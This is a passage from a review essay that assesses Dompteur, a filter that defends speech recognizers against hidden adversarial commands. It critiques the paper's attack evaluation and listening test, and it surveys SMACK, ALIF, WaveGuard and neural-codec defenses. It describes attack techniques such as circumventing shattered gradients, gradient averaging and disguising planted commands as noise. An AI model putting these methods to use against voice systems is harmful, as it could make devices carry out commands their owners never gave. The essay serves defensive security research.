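This is the substitution that the team mentions when explaining why it set no limit on the perturbation. Dompteur still transcribes most ordinary speech correctly at Φ = 14, so finding such a recording should be easy. In a segment where $c$ and $x$ are equally loud and unrelated, this perturbation has about twice the energy of the original, which gives a ratio of −3 decibels. Pauses in the original would lower the average, but replacing the whole recording could well score better than the −15.62 decibels at Φ = 12. A person would hear the command, but the result is still poor as a test of the search, because the attack missed a solution that is simple to construct.

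According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), an attack allowed unlimited distortion should reach 100% success. If it doesn't, the defense may merely be disrupting the attacker's gradient, and the attack should be improved. Carlini and colleagues give the same advice and recommend reporting the distortion of unlimited attacks instead of their success rate. The Dompteur paper reports both, but its distortion figures leave out every recording on which the attack failed, which is 48 out of 50 at Φ = 12.

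The results at different learning rates support the same conclusion. At Φ = 9, the number of successes rose from 4 at the lowest rate to 10, 20 and 23 at the highest. It had not leveled off, so an even higher rate might have produced more. The two successes at Φ = 12 were on different recordings, one at each of the two highest rates. If an attack on a recording succeeds at one learning rate and fails at another, the failed search missed a perturbation that exists.

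The mask is a plausible cause. Athalye and colleagues use the term "shattered gradients" for gradients that are missing or wrong because a defense contains a step that doesn't respond smoothly to changes in its input. To get around this, they run the real filter when computing the output but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The simplest approximation is to assume that the filter leaves the sound unchanged. In Dompteur, this would give the attacker a gradient for deleted components too. The attacker would need some care, because Kaldi takes logarithms after the filter, and the slope of a logarithm grows without limit near zero.

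This might not help. Tramèr and colleagues tried both approaches on a defense that drops random pixels from images, and the gradient that accounted for the dropped pixels did only slightly worse than the one that didn't. But Dompteur's mask isn't random. The attacker can bring a component back by making it louder, so knowing which components are useful may matter more.

A closer precedent is a defense that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero. Ordinary gradients were nearly useless against it because tiny changes in the input switched signals on and off. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of each image. This reduced the stronger version's accuracy under attack to 0.16%, compared with the 50% its designers had reported. The same averaging could work on Dompteur, which also keeps strong components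 and deletes weak ones. An attacker could also start from a successful attack at Φ = 9 and raise Φ gradually.

Eisenhofer and colleagues reply to some of this in their paper. They plotted the attack's word error rate over 2,000 steps and say the curves show that it had converged. They accept that other combinations of recording and target may work, and call for research into new attacks. Convergence rules out the simplest explanation, that the attack needed more time, but a search can also converge on a poor solution, and the team observed that low learning rates tend to lead to this. Carlini and colleagues recommend two further checks, random starting points and attacks that don't use gradients, and the Dompteur paper reports neither. It discusses attackers without gradient access only as weaker opponents, who would probably have to add more noise.

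The strongest argument in the team's favor is that its main claim concerns audibility. The filter deletes faint components however the attack is designed, so no improvement in the search would let an attacker use them. This distinguishes Dompteur from defenses that work only by confusing the attacker. A better search could still change how much noise an attack needs in the remaining sound, especially at the recommended setting of Φ = 12 or more.

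## Whether an audible attack is a harmless one

Making an attack audible helps the victim only if someone hears the noise, suspects an attack and steps in. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested whether people hear the noise. Other researchers have tested whether listeners become suspicious, with mixed results.

### The listening test

The team recruited 355 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each person rated six versions of each of six recordings (two of speech, two of music and two of birdsong) on a scale from 0 for bad to 100 for excellent. The versions were the original, a hidden attack on plain Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12, and a degraded copy. The team made the degraded copy by adding a mix of noise from the attacks to the original, so that it was at least 6 decibels noisier than any attack in the set.

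Which version people heard explained 76.5% of the variation in their ratings (η² = .765), a very large effect. The team concludes that Dompteur forces attackers to make noise that people can hear.

But η² covers all six versions together, including the original and the degraded copy, which were bound to get very different ratings. The team even excluded participants who couldn't tell those two apart. Suppose the originals averaged 95 points, the degraded copies 5, and all four attacks 50, and that individual ratings varied around each average with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. The variance between versions would be 675 and the variance within them about 207, so

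$$\eta^2 = \frac{675}{675 + 207} \approx 0.765$$

The published figure would therefore be possible even if attacks on Dompteur sounded no worse than attacks on plain Kaldi.

The team also ran a more informative analysis, fitting a straight line to the ratings for each type of sound. They apparently numbered the versions from 1 to 6, in order from the original to the degraded copy. If listeners had rated the four attacks alike, the line could explain at most 71% of the variation, however closely the listeners agreed. It explained 82% for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. So at least for speech and music, some attacks sounded worse than others, and the downward slope suggests that they got worse as Φ rose.

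The team had few attacks to choose from. It used only recordings on which the attacks had succeeded against Kaldi and all three versions of Dompteur, and picked those that were cleanest at Φ = 12. In the main experiment on speech, only two attacks succeeded at that setting. If the samples came from there, listeners heard both, and the perturbation in each had more than 20 times the energy of the original, so it would be unsurprising that people noticed.

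Unlike a victim, the participants also had the original to compare with and were thinking about sound quality, because the team asked them about it. The test is good evidence that people can hear the noise, but it doesn't measure how many would suspect an attack.

### Audible but plausible

Someone who hears noise in a recording may think it is just a bad recording. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, make this objection for speaker identification, where a system decides who is talking, as when a bank checks a caller's voice. They call an attack imperceptible if people can't tell it from the original under varied listening conditions. They call it plausible if people trained to spot odd inputs believe it could have arisen naturally, say on a noisy phone line. If they are right that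 an attacker needs only plausibility, which is easier to achieve, a defense can make every attack audible and still not stop the ones that sound plausible.

Their own experiment partly supports Dompteur. They trained online workers for a few minutes by playing six examples and telling them the right answers, then had them judge 30 more recordings as normal, abnormal or "unsure". The 119 workers who passed the team's checks called one well-known attack, which hides commands in songs, abnormal in 93.7% of cases.

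The same listeners, however, called genuine but noisy recordings abnormal 46.22% of the time. A person who raises that many false alarms will soon stop reporting suspicious audio. One clearly audible attack, whose perturbation limit was 100 times higher than in the team's stealthy setting, passed as normal slightly more often than the genuine noisy recordings.

Neither result applies directly to a voice assistant. A song is strange on a bank's phone line, but people often play songs in a living room, so the 93.7% figure probably overstates how suspicious they would be at home. The audible attack that passed as normal only had to make the system identify the wrong speaker, which is easier than making it transcribe a chosen sentence and usually takes less noise.

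How suspicious the noise sounds also depends on Φ. In the successful attacks on speech at Φ = 12, the noise had on average about 36 times the energy of the original, which would be hard to explain as a bad phone connection. At Φ = 6 it had about three times the energy, which is closer to hearing someone talk in a loud room.

### Attacks that people hear and misunderstand

Listeners can notice a sound without realizing that it contains a command. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, planted short phrases such as "open the door" in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. They designed the clips to work through a loudspeaker or a radio, and the recognizer DeepSpeech transcribed the planted phrase every time. They played each of six clips to 25 people. Depending on the clip, between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, but nobody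 heard the phrase. Even when told that the clip contained a voice and given eight phrases to choose from, at most two people in each group picked the right one, fewer than the roughly three expected from guessing. One listener compared the sound to a bad Skype connection, and another thought there were birds in the background.

In one of the Bach clips, the perturbation had almost as much energy as the music (a ratio of 0.2 decibels), yet 13 of the 25 listeners noticed nothing abnormal. Successful attacks on Dompteur with music at Φ = 12 averaged 1.94 decibels. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Yakura and Sakuma measured the clip as a whole instead of averaging over short segments. But a ratio near zero doesn't guarantee that people will notice the perturbation.

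An attacker may not need to add noise. In *SMACK*, Yu, Chang and colleagues instead changed how a sentence is spoken, including its rhythm and pitch. A generative model produces new deliveries of the same words in the same voice, and a search finds one that the recognizer transcribes as the sentence the attacker chose. The attack succeeded in 84.9% of attempts on average across five recognizers, without access to their internals.

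People can hear everything in an attack recording and still find nothing wrong with it. In a study with 168 listeners, people transcribed the altered speech almost as well as the originals, with a word error rate of 4.68% compared with 2.15% for the originals. They rated its quality at 3.58 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for the originals and 1.89 for an older attack that adds noise.

This is probably the most awkward case for Dompteur. The altered speech is mostly well above the hearing threshold, so the filter would leave much of it intact. Yu and colleagues didn't test Dompteur, and its retrained network might respond differently from the ones they attacked. They did test two detectors, one of which Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated by other means. That one scored 0.534 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack also has a serious limit. It works best when the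 planted sentence sounds similar to the original, so an attacker can't turn just any recording into just any command.

*ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with synthetic speech of the command and distorts it until people can't understand it but commercial recognizers still can. The method doesn't limit how loud the sound is. In one scenario, the attacker puts it in the soundtrack of an online video. Viewers hear stuttering and blame their internet connection, while the automatic subtitles show the attacker's text.

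It is doubtful how incomprehensible the sound is. Twenty volunteers got 80% of the words wrong, but the five native English speakers among them got only 55% wrong, and several reviewers of the paper found the samples easy to understand.

Cheng and colleagues didn't test Dompteur, but they tried simple frequency filters on 44 samples that had fooled the recognizers. Removing sound below 500 hertz left 13.64% of the samples working, and removing sound above 6,000 hertz left 36.36%. The samples were not designed to get past filters, so these figures are weak evidence of how the filters would do against an attacker who prepares for them. Dompteur's band-pass filter cuts less at both ends, keeping 200 to 7,000 hertz, so it would probably stop fewer samples by itself.

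### When nobody is listening

Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker plays the sound while the owner isn't using the device. If the room is empty, nobody hears the noise. Nobody may hear it in a file sent straight to a transcription service, either. Dompteur doesn't raise an alarm itself. It passes on the planted sentence like any other, and a device may act on it before a person in the room has worked out what the noise was.

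The objection that audible attacks still work when nobody is listening is weaker than it first appears, because the attacker could then simply play a recording of someone saying the command. That takes no technical skill and works on any recognizer that accepts commands from anyone. Hiding a command is worth the trouble mainly when someone might hear it. Attacks in an empty room are a problem for voice control in general and need other remedies, such as checking who is speaking or asking for confirmation before unlocking a door.

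Audible noise can also help after an attack, if the system keeps its recordings. Travers and colleagues describe trained bank staff who listen to a suspicious login after a customer reports it. These listeners have time and know what to listen for, and they would have a better chance of detecting an attack that Dompteur has made audible than a perturbation hidden below the hearing threshold.

### Hearing the command itself

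Eisenhofer and colleagues write that an attack should ultimately have to change a recording so much that a listener hears the planted sentence, not just noise. They call Dompteur "a first successful step into that direction".

Reaching that goal would mostly answer the plausibility objection. People may blame static on a bad connection, but not a voice saying "unlock the front door". It would also deal with SMACK in principle, because a delivery that still sounds like the original sentence would no longer fool the recognizer.

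There is little evidence on how close Dompteur comes to this goal. The team collected quality ratings but didn't ask listeners to write down what they heard, so nobody knows whether they could make out "send secret financial report" in the noise. An inexpensive way to measure progress directly would be to repeat the 2019 test, in which listeners typed what they understood, using attacks on Dompteur.

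Filtering also probably won't be enough, because it doesn't make the components it keeps resemble speech. An attacker can still search for loud patterns that the network transcribes as words but a person hears as static. To prevent this, the network would have to learn to recognize words as people do, and removing faint sounds from its training data seems unlikely to achieve that.

### Defenses that don't depend on a listener

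WaveGuard, by Hussain and colleagues, uses software to detect attacks instead of relying on a person to hear them. It transcribes each recording before and after altering the sound, and raises an alarm if the two transcriptions differ too much. This relies on the alteration disrupting the sentence an attacker has planted. In the team's example, a genuine question about the weather is transcribed the same way both times, while the two transcriptions of an attack differ by 72% of their characters.

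The team also attacked WaveGuard with complete knowledge of how it works. Simple compression and filtering were much easier to defeat than methods that reduce the recording to a description based on speech perception and then rebuild the audio from it. One of these methods keeps only the energy in a set of frequency bands spaced roughly as the ear separates them. This result fits the general idea behind Dompteur, that attackers exploit the information people don't use. But WaveGuard uses the rebuilt audio only for a comparison, so its success doesn't show that a recognizer running on such audio would be safe.

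Dorothea Kolossa, one of Dompteur's designers, has since also worked on detecting attacks. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) look for attacks in the probabilities that a recognizer assigns to each possible piece of text at each moment. For example, they measure the highest probability and how evenly the rest is spread. Their method works with any recognizer that produces such probabilities.

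A more ambitious aim is to recover the right transcription. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) puts neural audio codecs, which are compression programs built from neural networks, in front of two newer recognizers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The codecs describe sound using entries from a series of codebooks, each adding detail the previous ones missed, so using fewer codebooks discards more. The team didn't retrain the codecs or the recognizers. The attacks only had to cause transcription errors, and they could change the recording only very slightly.

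| Processing before recognition | Whisper: word error rate | wav2vec 2.0: word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| MP3 | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Opus (ordinary compression) | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| EnCodec (neural) | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| DAC (neural) | 11.07% | 6.28% |
| Mimi (neural) | 8.94% | 5.17% |

Without any attack or codec, the error rates were 5.25% for Whisper and 3.94% for wav2vec 2.0, so the neural codecs removed most of the errors the attack had caused. But the attacker in this experiment didn't know about the codecs.

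Prescott and colleagues then ran two attacks that took the codec into account. The first computed the gradient as if the codec left the sound unchanged, which made the defense look stronger than it was. The second replaced the abrupt choice of a codebook entry with a smooth blend of entries. A medium number of codebooks had given the best protection in earlier tests, but that advantage largely disappeared under the second attack. Replacing Dompteur's mask with a similar blend might also give an attacker a more useful gradient.

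Dompteur is designed to guarantee less than these defenses, but against a stronger attacker. Hussain et al. and Prescott et al. both limit how much the attacker may change the recording. Without a limit, the attacker could substitute a clearly spoken command. WaveGuard would probably get the same transcription twice and raise no alarm, and a codec would preserve the command like any other clear speech. A person nearby would hear it, which is all that Dompteur is meant to ensure. A detector could therefore complement Dompteur by catching attacks that people hear but misunderstand, while Dompteur's filter makes attacks on the detector louder.

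### Newer recognizers

Eisenhofer and colleagues say their method can be applied to any speech recognizer, but they tested it only on Kaldi. The later studies of SMACK, ALIF and neural codecs all use other recognizers, and none tests Dompteur's filter.

The MP3 results from Prescott and colleagues are the closest comparison to Dompteur, because MP3 also relies on a model of hearing. MP3 compression roughly halved Whisper's error rate under attack but raised that of wav2vec 2.0. Neither result is much evidence about Dompteur, because the team compressed the audio to 8 kilobits per second, which removes far more than inaudible sound, and the recognizers had not been trained to handle it.

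A fair test would require putting the Bochum team's standalone filter in front of a newer recognizer and retraining that recognizer on filtered speech. The retraining would take a lot of computation, because large modern recognizers are trained on far more speech than the team used for Kaldi.
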